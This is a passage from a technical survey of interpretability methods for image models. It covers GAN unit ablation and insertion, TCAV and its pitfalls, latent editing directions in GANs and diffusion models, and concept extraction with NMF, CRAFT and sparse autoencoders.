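The limit made the comparison between objects fair, but it leaves both explanations possible. A better test would ablate more and more units until the object disappeared, and check what else changed. The researchers did something similar for trees in the church GAN, where larger ablations removed more trees and left the buildings in place.

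The kitchen GAN's window unit, 314, was sometimes inactive when the image contained a large window. Its label is still useful as a prediction, and the unit may well draw part of a window when active, but it is not the generator's only representation of "window". The bedroom result shows the same for a set of 20 units.

When ablation removed the trees from the church GAN's images, walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues concluded that the generator had computed details of the building that the trees would have hidden. But the layers after the ablation could instead have filled the gap using the surrounding features. Reading the building's features at those positions before the ablation would help distinguish the two explanations.

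### Inserting a door

Bau and colleagues turned on 20 door units at one position in the fourth layer of the church GAN. A door usually appeared if the position was on a building, and its size, style and material suited the wall. Nothing visible happened if the position was in the sky or on a tree. In 2020, Bau and colleagues repeated the test at every position in 10,000 pictures. The best places to add a door were on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and adding one in trees or sky was nearly impossible.

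To find out where the failed insertions disappeared, Bau and colleagues measured the change in each later layer relative to each unit's normal activation. The same insertion in layer 4 caused changes that grew through the following layers and peaked at layer 12. Near the end of the network, insertions on buildings caused larger changes than insertions near trees and sky. Later layers can therefore amplify or suppress an insertion, depending on what surrounds it. The researchers could not explain how the suppression works.

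Activating the door units thus encourages the generator to draw a door, but whether one appears and what it looks like also depend on other units and on later layers. Bau and colleagues used this for editing in a painting program where each concept controls 20 units. Painting "dome" over a steeple turns on the dome units at those positions, and the generator produces a dome that fits that church.

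This result may not mean that the generator has learned a rule against doors in the sky. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2018) points out that an intervention can push a network's internal values outside their normal range, and the output then may not reflect how the network usually works. Door units at full strength among sky features may be a combination that never occurs during normal generation. The later layers might ignore it because they have learned where doors belong, or simply because nothing in training prepared them to turn it into a door.

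Besserve and colleagues replace the forced constant with values from another picture. They generate two pictures from separate random inputs, then regenerate the first with one group of units set to the values it had in the second. Averaging the change at each pixel over many pairs gives a map of the region the group influences. They apply this to faces and to BigGAN, which generates all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and group units whose maps are similar.

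The borrowed values within the group actually occur together, but they may still combine unnaturally with the rest of the layer, so this only reduces the problem. The method needs no segmentation model, but its maps show only where a group has an effect, and a person has to work out what the group produces. Besserve and colleagues argue that groups are the right level of analysis because the activities of single units can be too closely linked for any one unit to have a separate meaning.

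### Unit ablation in StyleGAN2

StyleGAN2 is a later design for photorealistic faces and scenes. Unlike Progressive GAN, it converts the random input into style parameters, including one for each unit, and uses them to rescale each layer's weights for every new picture. Tousi and colleagues note that this makes it hard to identify one fixed set of faulty units for the whole model. When they ranked units separately for each picture, FID on 100 flawed faces improved only from 117.91 to 113.08.

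Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, did apply unit ablation directly to a StyleGAN2 trained on churches. The model sometimes drew text resembling the watermarks of stock photographs. The researchers marked the text in ten pictures, found the 60 units that correlated with it most, and switched off either 30 or all 60. They compared this with a change to the weights of one layer, and counted the visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures:

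| Change to the model | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units off | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units off | 0 | 4 |
| Weight change | 0 | 0 |

Switching off all 60 units also distorted the churches, while the weight change left them mostly intact. It treats the layer as a lookup table, in which the features at a position are the key and the pattern that the layer draws there is the value. The researchers altered the value for the watermark's key and kept the other entries as close as possible to what they were:

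new weights = old weights + Λdᵀ

Here d = C⁻¹k* is a direction in the space of the layer's input units, where k* is the key and C describes how the input features usually vary together. Λ sets how much each output changes in response to d. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to features that are common elsewhere, so the edit interferes less with other pictures.

The result suggests that a particular mixture of units matches the watermark more precisely than any list of units does. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the weight change was also fitted to a target picture from which ablating 30 units had already removed the text cleanly.

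The same method changed a relationship between objects. In a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, forcing the window units on also added reflections to shiny tabletops. After Bau and colleagues altered one direction in one layer, adding windows weakened the reflections instead. The link between windows and reflections is therefore partly stored in weights that can change independently of the window units.

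### Other ways of dissecting later GANs

Most other studies of later GANs replaced part of the procedure. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) kept the segmentation model but replaced StyleGAN2's activation maps with gradient maps, which show how much each pixel would change if one unit's style parameter changed slightly. They compared these maps with regions such as hair and mouth in 1,000 pictures. A unit counted as local if the same region matched its gradient map best in most pictures, and did so at least twice as often as any other region.

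In a face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 units were local, and about a third of those affected clothes. A bedroom model had 421 local units and a car model had 913. As in Progressive GAN, nearly all the local units were in the middle layers. Separate units controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring. A gradient map is closer to causal evidence than an activation map, because it measures how a change affects the output, but it describes only small changes. Also, a unit that alters the ear's shape controls one property of an ear rather than the concept "ear".

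*Interpreting Class Conditional GANs with Channel Awareness* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much each unit in BigGAN matters to a class without using segmentation. The chosen class sets a scale γ and a shift β for each unit, which turn its normalised input x into γx + β, and ReLU then sets negative values to zero. If γ is positive, only inputs above −β/γ produce a non-zero output. If the inputs follow a bell curve, γ = 2 and β = 1 give a cut-off of −0.5, which about 69% of inputs exceed, while changing β to −3 raises the cut-off to 1.5, which only about 7% exceed. He and colleagues expect a unit to matter more to a class when its average cut-off for that class is lower.

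Switching off groups of units supported this. Switching off the units with the lowest cut-offs destroyed features such as a dog's fur type or a mushroom's stem, while switching off those with the highest made almost no difference. When He and colleagues switched off units one at a time, predicted importance correlated at 0.50 on average with the drop in a classifier's score for the intended class. They had smoothed the scores across neighbouring units in the ranking, which tends to raise the correlation. Similar classes shared many of their 100 most important units, while cars and dogs shared almost none. These results link units to whole classes but don't show which object or part each unit draws.

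Two other projects labelled or matched BigGAN's units without testing what the units cause. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, people described 8,736 units from two BigGAN models in their own words, which avoids the problem of missing labels such as "letterbox". *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) matched units in BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL with units in classifiers and other recognition networks. It ran 1,600 generated pictures through the recognition networks and kept pairs of units that were each among the other's five closest matches by correlation of their activation maps. It typically found about 50 shared concepts, including heads, hands, contours and shading. Agreement between separately trained networks makes it less likely that a match is an accident of one model, but the evidence is still correlational.

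Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for concepts in combinations of units rather than in single units. They enlarged the activation maps from all the internal layers of a generator to the size of the picture, and learned one weighted sum of them for each concept. The concept with the highest sum at a pixel becomes that pixel's label. In Progressive GAN and StyleGAN2, this method scored within 3.5% of more complex, nonlinear methods at reproducing a segmentation model's labels. The gap was slightly larger, but under 8%, for StyleGAN models of bedrooms and churches.

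So a generator can represent an object simply, as a weighted sum of units, even if no single unit matches it well. This weakens the case for treating the best-matching unit as the concept, since other units carry information about the object too. But a weighted sum that identifies trees doesn't necessarily cause the generator to draw them. Xu and Zheng's sums include layers close to the output, where the tree is already largely formed, and those layers may only reflect what earlier layers have determined.

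## Concept directions in classifiers and generators

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) showed how to find a direction in activation space for any concept a user can illustrate with pictures, and how to test whether a classifier is sensitive to it. However, the test can give a high score to concepts that the classifier ignores. In a generator, researchers can move along a direction and look at the resulting picture, where more has often changed than the direction's name suggests.

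### Testing with concept activation vectors

The method, TCAV, needs a trained classifier, a choice of layer, and a concept such as "striped":

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the layer's activations as one long vector per picture.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors. The vector at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector, or CAV.
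4. For each photograph of a class, such as "zebra", calculate whether the class score would rise if the activations moved slightly along the CAV.
5. Count the share of photographs for which it would.

Step 4 uses a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the layer's activations for photograph x, h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a zebra score, and v is the CAV. The TCAV score is then

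TCAV = (images of the class with S(x) > 0) / (all images of the class)

If the zebra score would rise for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. Only the sign of S(x) matters, so an increase too small to affect any decision counts as much as a large one.

Any two sets of pictures produce some vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV about 500 times, each time with different random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Other researchers compare the scores with those of CAVs trained only on random pictures. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the score failed the significance test.

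A few dozen examples can be enough to find a concept direction. With 30 pictures per concept from an image search, "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. This is consistent with the muscular arms in *Inceptionism*'s dumbbell images.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they knew roughly the right answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of the captions replaced by random words. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions. If it stayed high, the network relied on the picture and not the caption. All four networks relied on the picture to recognise cabs, and the picture's TCAV score was higher than the caption's in each. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the picture's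 TCAV score also rose.

Fifty people tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a class score. They identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. TCAV clearly did better, but this was an easy case because a caption and a photographed cab are easier to separate than most concepts, which overlap more.

### Directions that mix several concepts

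In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes, so they could control which properties occurred together. When colour and shape were independent, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles". When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" scored high too. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on redness. Red could still have a small effect without causing errors, and TCAV would count that as much as a large one. A simpler explanation is that the test for "red" was partly a test for "triangle", because the CAVs for the two became more alike as the properties occurred together more often.

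Results also depend on the layer. For one class of shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the CAVs in both layers separated the examples with over 93% accuracy. Part of the reason is that adding the same vector to every picture's activations in one layer changes the next layer's activations by different amounts for different pictures. Suppose a unit's value before ReLU is −2 for one picture and 3 for another. Adding 1 to both values leaves the first output at 0 and raises the second from 3 to 4.

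Nicolson and colleagues measured how often this matters in an ImageNet ResNet-50, using six classes and 16 concepts. Their agreement score is 1 if a concept affects the class score in the same direction in every layer, and 0 if it raises the score in half the layers and lowers it in the other half. The average agreement score was 0.87, but 14% were 0.5 or lower, meaning the concept had the opposite effect in at least a quarter of the layers.

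A CAV also depends on the choice of examples. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the CAV can represent "striped on the left". The random pictures matter too, because they determine the other side of the boundary. For a skin-cancer classifier, CAVs trained against random images separated medical concepts with only 50 to 65% accuracy. Using images labelled as lacking the concept raised this to 60 to 75%. However, CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often the most similar pairs, probably because they had the same negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores.

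Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that a CAV's variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples. Using more examples therefore makes repeated CAVs agree more closely, but it can't correct a poor choice of pictures to sample from. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, showed that the vector can depend strongly on that choice, which is often arbitrary.

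### Concepts a classifier encodes but does not use

Even a good CAV shows only that a layer contains information about a concept. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, proposed changing the concept in the image and measuring how the output changes:

causal concept effect = (average output with the concept) − (average output without it)

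One experiment trained networks to distinguish horizontal from vertical bars whose colour correlated with their orientation. When 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green, the network still learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar while keeping the rest of the image the same did not change the prediction, so the causal effect of colour was 0, but its TCAV score was 1.0.

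In another experiment, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. These are some of the results, with causal effects measured by editing the images directly:

| Training images | Causal effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of horizontal and 40% of vertical bars red | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 99% of horizontal and 1% of vertical bars red | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Object in 60% of bathrooms and 40% of showers | 0.13 | 0.72 |
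| Object in 99% of bathrooms and 50% of showers | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Object in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The two columns use different scales. TCAV counts images, while the causal effect measures how much the output changes, so a score of 1.00 beside an effect of 0.58 is not an error in itself. TCAV clearly failed where it gave high scores to networks that ignored colour. This was probably because most green bars were vertical, so the CAV for "green" also pointed partly towards "vertical", which the networks did use.

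Experimenters can recolour a drawn bar exactly, but they can't easily turn a photograph of a blonde woman into the same photograph with dark hair. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a generative model to produce pairs of pictures that differ in one concept. Where the true effects were known, the estimates from these pairs were close to them, at 0.59 against a true 0.58 for the most biased bars and 0.65 against a true 0.69 for the most biased bathrooms. But the generative model learns from the same biased images as the classifier, so if cars and bicycles usually appear together, it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle.

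### Recommendations for auditing a classifier

Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, checking that CAVs for related concepts are similar in the expected way, and plotting where in the image a CAV has its largest values. These checks can expose a bad CAV, but they don't show whether the network uses the concept.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested this with skin-cancer classifiers. One classifier had never seen images with a microscope-lens artefact during training, so the artefact's true importance was zero. They audited it on images in which the artefact often accompanied melanoma. As this correlation increased, a linear probe, which measures how well a linear model can predict a concept from a layer, assigned the artefact up to 12% of total importance.

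The alternative, ICON, analyses all the labelled concepts together with the correct class. It estimates how much of a layer's variation each one explains, and assigns any shared variation to the strongest contributor. ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the unlearned artefact. In classifiers trained to rely on the artefact, its share rose as high as 43%. But assigning shared variation to the strongest contributor is a convention, so ICON could miss a weaker concept that the network uses. ICON also reports how much variation the concepts leave unexplained, so users can see when their list may be incomplete.

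Rane and colleagues recommend following a concept through several layers and confirming any finding with a separate test. For example, a network predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and ICON's results suggested that it was mainly detecting the person's sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This drop is much stronger evidence for ICON's result than another importance score would be.

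Other researchers calculate the direction differently. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the pattern CAV, which is based on how activations vary with the concept rather than on how best to separate the examples. Suppose unit A carries the concept plus some noise, and unit B carries only the same noise. A linear classifier can recover the concept as A − B, so its CAV includes B, although B is unrelated to the concept. The pattern CAV includes only A. This removes the error caused by noise, but not correlations between concepts. In Rane and colleagues' tests, a CAV of this type still assigned about 9% of the importance to a timestamp that the classifier had never seen in training.

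Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, start from the prediction instead of a concept. They search for the groups of directions that contribute most to a class score, which excludes directions the network does not use. For VGG-16's "basketball" class, they found four groups, which responded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. A person has to name the groups afterwards.

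### Directions in a GAN's input

A GAN produces a picture, so it has no class score to test a direction against. Researchers instead change its input, called a latent code, and examine the new picture themselves or measure it with another network. This is an intervention, like switching units on and off, but it affects the whole picture.

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, found directions for age, gender, smiling, glasses and head pose. For Progressive GAN, they generated 500,000 faces from random codes and had an attribute classifier score each face. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and trained a linear classifier to separate their codes. As in TCAV, the direction n is at right angles to the boundary. To edit a face with code z, they compute

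new code = z + αn

and generate the picture again. A positive α makes the face older, for example, and a negative α makes it younger.

The boundaries correctly classified over 95% of held-out extreme cases and over 75% of the remaining 480,000 faces. Some of the difference comes from ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones. The edits are stronger evidence than these accuracies, because they show that moving along the direction changes the picture. Shen and colleagues also labelled 4,000 flawed faces by hand and found a direction for image quality, which they used to repair flaws.

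These methods measure an edit by comparing the attribute classifier's scores before and after it. The comparison replaces TCAV's class score, but the same classifier also provided the labels used to find the direction. If it tends to wrongly score faces with glasses as older, the error affects both the direction and its evaluation. A rise in the "age" score also doesn't show what else changed in the image.

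### Removing age from the glasses direction

Older people were more likely to wear glasses in both the training photographs and the generated faces, and the directions for age and glasses were also correlated. Shen and colleagues measure this correlation as the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which equals their dot product when both vectors have length 1.

Suppose the directions for "glasses" (g) and "age" (a) have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5. One step along g moves the code by 1 in the glasses direction, but also by g · a = 0.5 in the age direction. To remove the second effect, subtract the part of g that lies along a:

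g′ = g − (g · a)a = g − 0.5a

The movement along age is now 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. But the movement along glasses has also dropped, from 1 to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. To restore the full effect, we multiply g′ by 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33, which makes the step 1.15 long instead of 1.

That is a small increase, but it grows quickly as the directions become more alike. At a cosine of 0.9, the step has to be 2.3 times as long as the original, and at a cosine of 1 there is no direction left to move along. Long steps are a problem because they lead to codes the generator rarely or never receives. Fewer than one random code in a million lies more than 5 units from a given boundary. When Shen and colleagues moved codes too far in the gender direction, the face no longer looked like the same person.

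The projection allowed edits that made faces older without making them more masculine, and edits that added glasses without changing age or gender much. But it only guarantees that the code stays at the same distance from the age boundary. The generator is not linear, so the face can still look older. And if g partly encodes a style of glasses that mostly older people wear, the projection may remove some of that style too.

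### Finding directions without labels

Directions found from labels cover only the attributes that someone thought to label. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) used principal component analysis (PCA), which needs no labels. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. A generator's random input varies equally in all directions, so PCA cannot single any out there. *GANSpace* instead applied PCA to the codes that StyleGAN computes from that input, and to the activations of an early layer in BigGAN, from which it then estimated the matching input directions.

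The early components captured large changes. In a StyleGAN2 trained on cats, fixing the first 8 of 512 components and randomising the rest kept the pose and camera angle but changed the cat and the background. Fixing eight random directions instead had no distinctive effect. This shows that PCA separates layout from appearance, but it doesn't label the components, so people have to inspect each one and decide what it does.

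Components often combined several concepts. One in the face model changed both head rotation and gender. StyleGAN receives its code separately at each layer, and applying this component only to the first three layers gave a purer rotation. But making a car sportier still moved it to an open road, and rotating a dog often opened its mouth. Härkönen and colleagues suspect that these links come from the training photographs, such as car advertisements. Some directions worked only on certain faces. The one that added wrinkles to adults did almost nothing to children, much as forcing door units on in the sky rarely produced a door.

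Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, confirmed that GANSpace's edits can be highly entangled. They got cleaner edits with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent rather than directions with the most variation.

Closed-form factorisation, which Shen and Zhou introduced in 2020, doesn't need sample images. A generator's first step multiplies the code by a weight matrix A, so adding a vector n to the code changes the result by An. The method finds the vectors of length 1 that make An largest, which are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA. It assumes that directions with a large effect on the first layer will also have a meaningful effect on the picture. Someone still has to check this by eye.

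### Directions inside diffusion models

A diffusion model has no compact input like a GAN's, because its starting noise is as large as the latent image. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) looked for directions in the U-Net's bottleneck, the middle layer where the grid is coarsest. They found that the same change there, such as one that adds a smile, has similar effects on different images.

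Each denoising step uses the predicted noise twice, once to estimate the finished image and once to put back some noise for the next step. Applying the change to both uses largely cancels its effect, so Kwon and colleagues applied it only to the estimate of the finished image. To find the changes, they trained a small network to make the output match a text description, as measured by CLIP. CLIP's match score therefore takes the place of a class score, and if CLIP doesn't fully separate "smiling" from "young", for example, the direction can mix them too.

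Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) found directions without text, using the Jacobian J, a table of how much each bottleneck value would change if each value of the noisy image changed slightly. They looked for the small changes n to the noisy image that make Jn largest. This resembles closed-form factorisation, except that J, unlike A, depends on the image and the denoising step. A direction found for one face may therefore need adjusting before it works on another.

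Diffusion transformers have no such bottleneck, and much of the recent work changes the prompt's representation instead. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods from 2025. Baumann and colleagues find a direction in the text embedding by comparing the noise predictions for contrasting prompts, such as "young person" and "old person", which requires knowing the attribute in advance. SliderSpace finds attributes automatically by applying PCA to CLIP embeddings of generated images, but CLIP may group images differently from the model that made them.

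ELROND derives its directions from the diffusion model itself. For a prompt such as "a picture of a cat", it works as follows:

1. Generate 10,000 images from the same prompt with different random noise.
2. Pick two of them, add noise to the first, and have the model predict the clean image.
3. Measure the squared difference between this prediction and the second image.
4. Backpropagate the difference to the vector for "cat", which shows how the vector would have to change to bring the prediction closer to the second image.
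5. Repeat this for 10,000 pairs, then use PCA or a sparse autoencoder to split the resulting gradients into separate directions.

The gradient passes through the prompt, so it leaves out image differences that the prompt can't control. To use a direction d, ELROND replaces the word's vector e with e + λd, where λ sets the strength.

Skierś and colleagues first tested whether ELROND finds the right directions in a small model that draws coloured shapes, where they knew which attributes the input controlled. ELROND correctly estimated the number of independent directions for squares (three) and triangles (four), and about 95% of the space it recovered matched the true one. For circles, it estimated eight directions instead of six, and the match was 73%.

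The true directions in large models are unknown, so ELROND measured how much its directions change the images. It used DreamSim, a measure of how different two images look to people. A step along an ELROND direction changed pictures of five concepts by 0.22 to 0.29, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for a random step of the same length. Random steps are a weak baseline, as random rotations are in network dissection, and a large change is not necessarily meaningful.

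They therefore used a vision-language model to compare 300 pairs of images and rate from 1 to 5 how much each aspect differed. For directions from the sparse autoencoder, the intended attribute averaged 4.79, while composition, background and style averaged 1.5 to 1.6. The model identified the intended attribute as the main difference in 97.7% of pairs, compared with 94.0% for SliderSpace. This is better evidence that the directions are specific, but the gap between the two methods is small and the ratings come from another network, which makes its own errors.

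The directions also restored some variety to a faster version of SDXL whose pictures had become repetitive. Adding random combinations of them brought its dog pictures much closer to the original model's, lowering FID from 50.25 to 25.13. For monster pictures, FID fell only from 103.95 to 99.63, and directions found with PCA raised it to 107.46.

Skierś and colleagues acknowledge that some directions have no clear interpretation. Changing the vector for one word can also alter other objects in the picture, because the model processes the words of a prompt together.

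## Splitting activations into concepts without labels

Unlike TCAV, methods such as ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders need no example pictures of a concept. They split a layer's activations into recurring directions, which people then name. Many of the directions match recognisable concepts, including some that researchers would not have thought to test. But another method, or the same method with different random starting values, can split the same layer differently, which makes it doubtful that the network itself uses these concepts.

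### One problem with different constraints

Most of these methods solve the same problem, as Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. Run a set of pictures through the network, record one layer, and write the results as a table A with a row for each picture and a column for each unit. Then find two tables, U and V, such that

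A ≈ UVᵀ

V is the dictionary, a set of k vectors in the layer's activation space, each of which should stand for a concept. U contains the coefficients, which give the amount of each concept in each picture. For a single picture with activation vector a, this means

a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

A photograph of a rabbit might be 3 times an "ear" vector plus 1 times a "grass" vector, for example.

A close approximation doesn't determine the vectors uniquely. The same photograph can also be written as 2 times (ear + grass) plus 1 times (ear − grass), so a dictionary containing those two mixtures would fit just as well. Each method therefore constrains U or V, and the constraint determines which concepts it finds.

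### Clustering pieces of photographs

ACE uses clustering. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, describe these steps for explaining one class:

1. Take about 50 photographs of the class and cut each one into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that small segments can capture textures and large ones whole objects.
2. Resize every segment to the network's input size and record its activations in a late layer.
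3. Use K-means to sort the segments into groups with similar activations, and discard those that lie far from their group's centre.
4. Treat each group as a concept and calculate its TCAV score for the class.

K-means represents each segment by the centre of its group, so the centres form the dictionary, and each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

Thirty people tried to spot the odd one out among six images. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts from Broden. They agreed less about names, with an average of 56% describing a concept with the most common word or a synonym.

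Surprisingly, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball for Inception-V3's "basketball" class. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 of the class's training photographs and found a jersey in 48. They also pasted pieces of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly, so the arrangement of the parts hardly mattered for those classes.

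Clustering is limited because it assigns each segment to only one concept. A patch of striped fur has to count as "striped" or "furry", or form a group of its own.

### Adding parts together

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows several concepts at once. No number in U or V may be negative, so a picture's activations must be a sum of parts and no concept can cancel another. PCA requires the dictionary vectors to be at right angles but allows negative numbers, so a single component can mean "more eyes and less mouth", which is efficient but hard to name.

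Fel and colleagues compared the three constraints on the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50, averaging over ten ImageNet classes. The last column shows how much the dictionary changed when they extracted it from different subsets of the pictures.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Coefficients equal to zero | Change in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
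| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |

PCA reconstructs the activations best, but its dictionary is the least stable. NMF comes close to PCA on error and to K-means on stability.

Two well-known methods use NMF. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduces one of them, ICE, which factorises the activation vectors at every position of a convolutional layer, so each concept comes with a map of where it appears. In a test of the concepts, 157 people saw images with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts the region matched. Across three combinations of network and dataset, they were right 63 to 81% of the time with NMF, 45 to 79% with clustering and 38 to 57% with PCA. NMF had the highest average each time, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant in only one of the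 three. PCA reproduced the classifier's predictions most faithfully, although people found its concepts hardest to match.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies NMF to random crops of the photographs. ACE fills the space around each segment with a uniform value, which can distort the activations. CRAFT uses crops instead because modern classifiers see many of them during training. It averages each unit's activation over all positions in the crop, then factorises the averages.

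Concepts often merge in late layers, so CRAFT can also split a confusing concept into sub-concepts. It takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for that concept and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. Non-experts found the odd one out among five crops 67% of the time for sub-concepts and 61% of the time for the original concepts. The gain for experts, from 70% to 75%, was not statistically significant.

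In one example, a ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT identified two main concepts behind the decision, dirt and ski trousers, which are common in pictures of people shovelling. A heat map could have shown that the astronaut's legs mattered, but not that the network treated them as ski trousers.

### Sparse autoencoders

NMF solves for all the coefficients together, which becomes slow with millions of pictures, and it can't handle the negative activations that many transformer layers produce. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids both problems by training a small network to calculate the coefficients. Its dictionary usually has many more vectors than the layer has units, but only a few of them are allowed to be active for any one input.

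Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version. For an activation vector x, the encoder calculates the feature strengths z, and the decoder uses them to produce the reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each row of W_enc measures how strongly one feature is present. Each column of W_dec is that feature's dictionary vector. The b terms are constants learned in training. Training minimises

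loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty on feature strengths, pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

The L1 penalty also weakens the features that stay active. Suppose x consists of a single feature with true strength 1. If the SAE encodes it with strength z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the encoded strength is 0.9.

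The TopK version needs no penalty. It keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)), with loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

With a fixed K, an image of a lone eagle in an empty sky gets as many features as an image of a crowded market. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so the number of features can vary between inputs. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoftSAE* that this variation is incidental, because several strong activations may be redundant or noisy. They train an extra network to predict how many features each input needs. Matryoshka SAEs arrange the features in nested groups, and each group has to reconstruct the activations using only its own features.

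### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two units stores three concepts in superposition, in directions 120 degrees apart:

- striped = (1, 0)
- furry = (−0.5, 0.87)
- metallic = (−0.5, −0.87)

A striped object of strength 1 gives x = (1, 0). If the SAE has learned exactly these vectors, uses them in both the encoder and the decoder, and has all its constants at zero, the encoder takes the dot product of x with each vector and gets 1 for striped and −0.5 for each of the other two. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, as does TopK with K = 1. The decoder then returns 1 × (1, 0), which is x.

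An object that is both striped and furry gives x = (0.5, 0.87). The readings are now 0.5, 0.5 and −1. With ReLU, or with K = 2, the SAE picks the right two concepts but at half their strength, so the reconstruction is only half as long as x.

The example also shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well using the wrong concepts. If everything striped in the training data is also furry, a single dictionary vector at (0.5, 0.87) reconstructs the activations for those pictures perfectly with one feature of strength 1. Two separate features would need a total strength of 2, doubling the penalty, so the SAE will learn "striped fur" as one feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together.

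### How much a concept matters to a decision

As with CAVs, a layer can encode a concept that the classifier doesn't use. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass, which may help to reconstruct the activations for a photograph of a St Bernard but not to recognise the breed. To measure a concept's importance, researchers change the coefficients u and feed the reconstruction uVᵀ into the rest of the network.

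A concept's contribution to the class score is simplest to calculate in the second-to-last layer, where the score is a weighted sum of the units. Each concept contributes its coefficient multiplied by a fixed weight. For example, grass with a coefficient of 5 and a weight of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the score, while the dog's head with a coefficient of 2 and a weight of 3 adds 6. TCAV, the importance measure used in ACE, doesn't account for the size of an effect, so it would give both concepts a score of 1.

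In earlier layers the effect of one concept can depend on the others. CRAFT therefore uses total Sobol indices, a tool from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and records how much the class score Y varies:

importance of concept i = (average variance of Y when only coefficient i changes) / (variance of Y when all of them change)

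For the St Bernard, the variances for the head and the grass are proportional to 6² and 0.5², so the head gets 99.3% of the importance and the grass 0.7%. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking.

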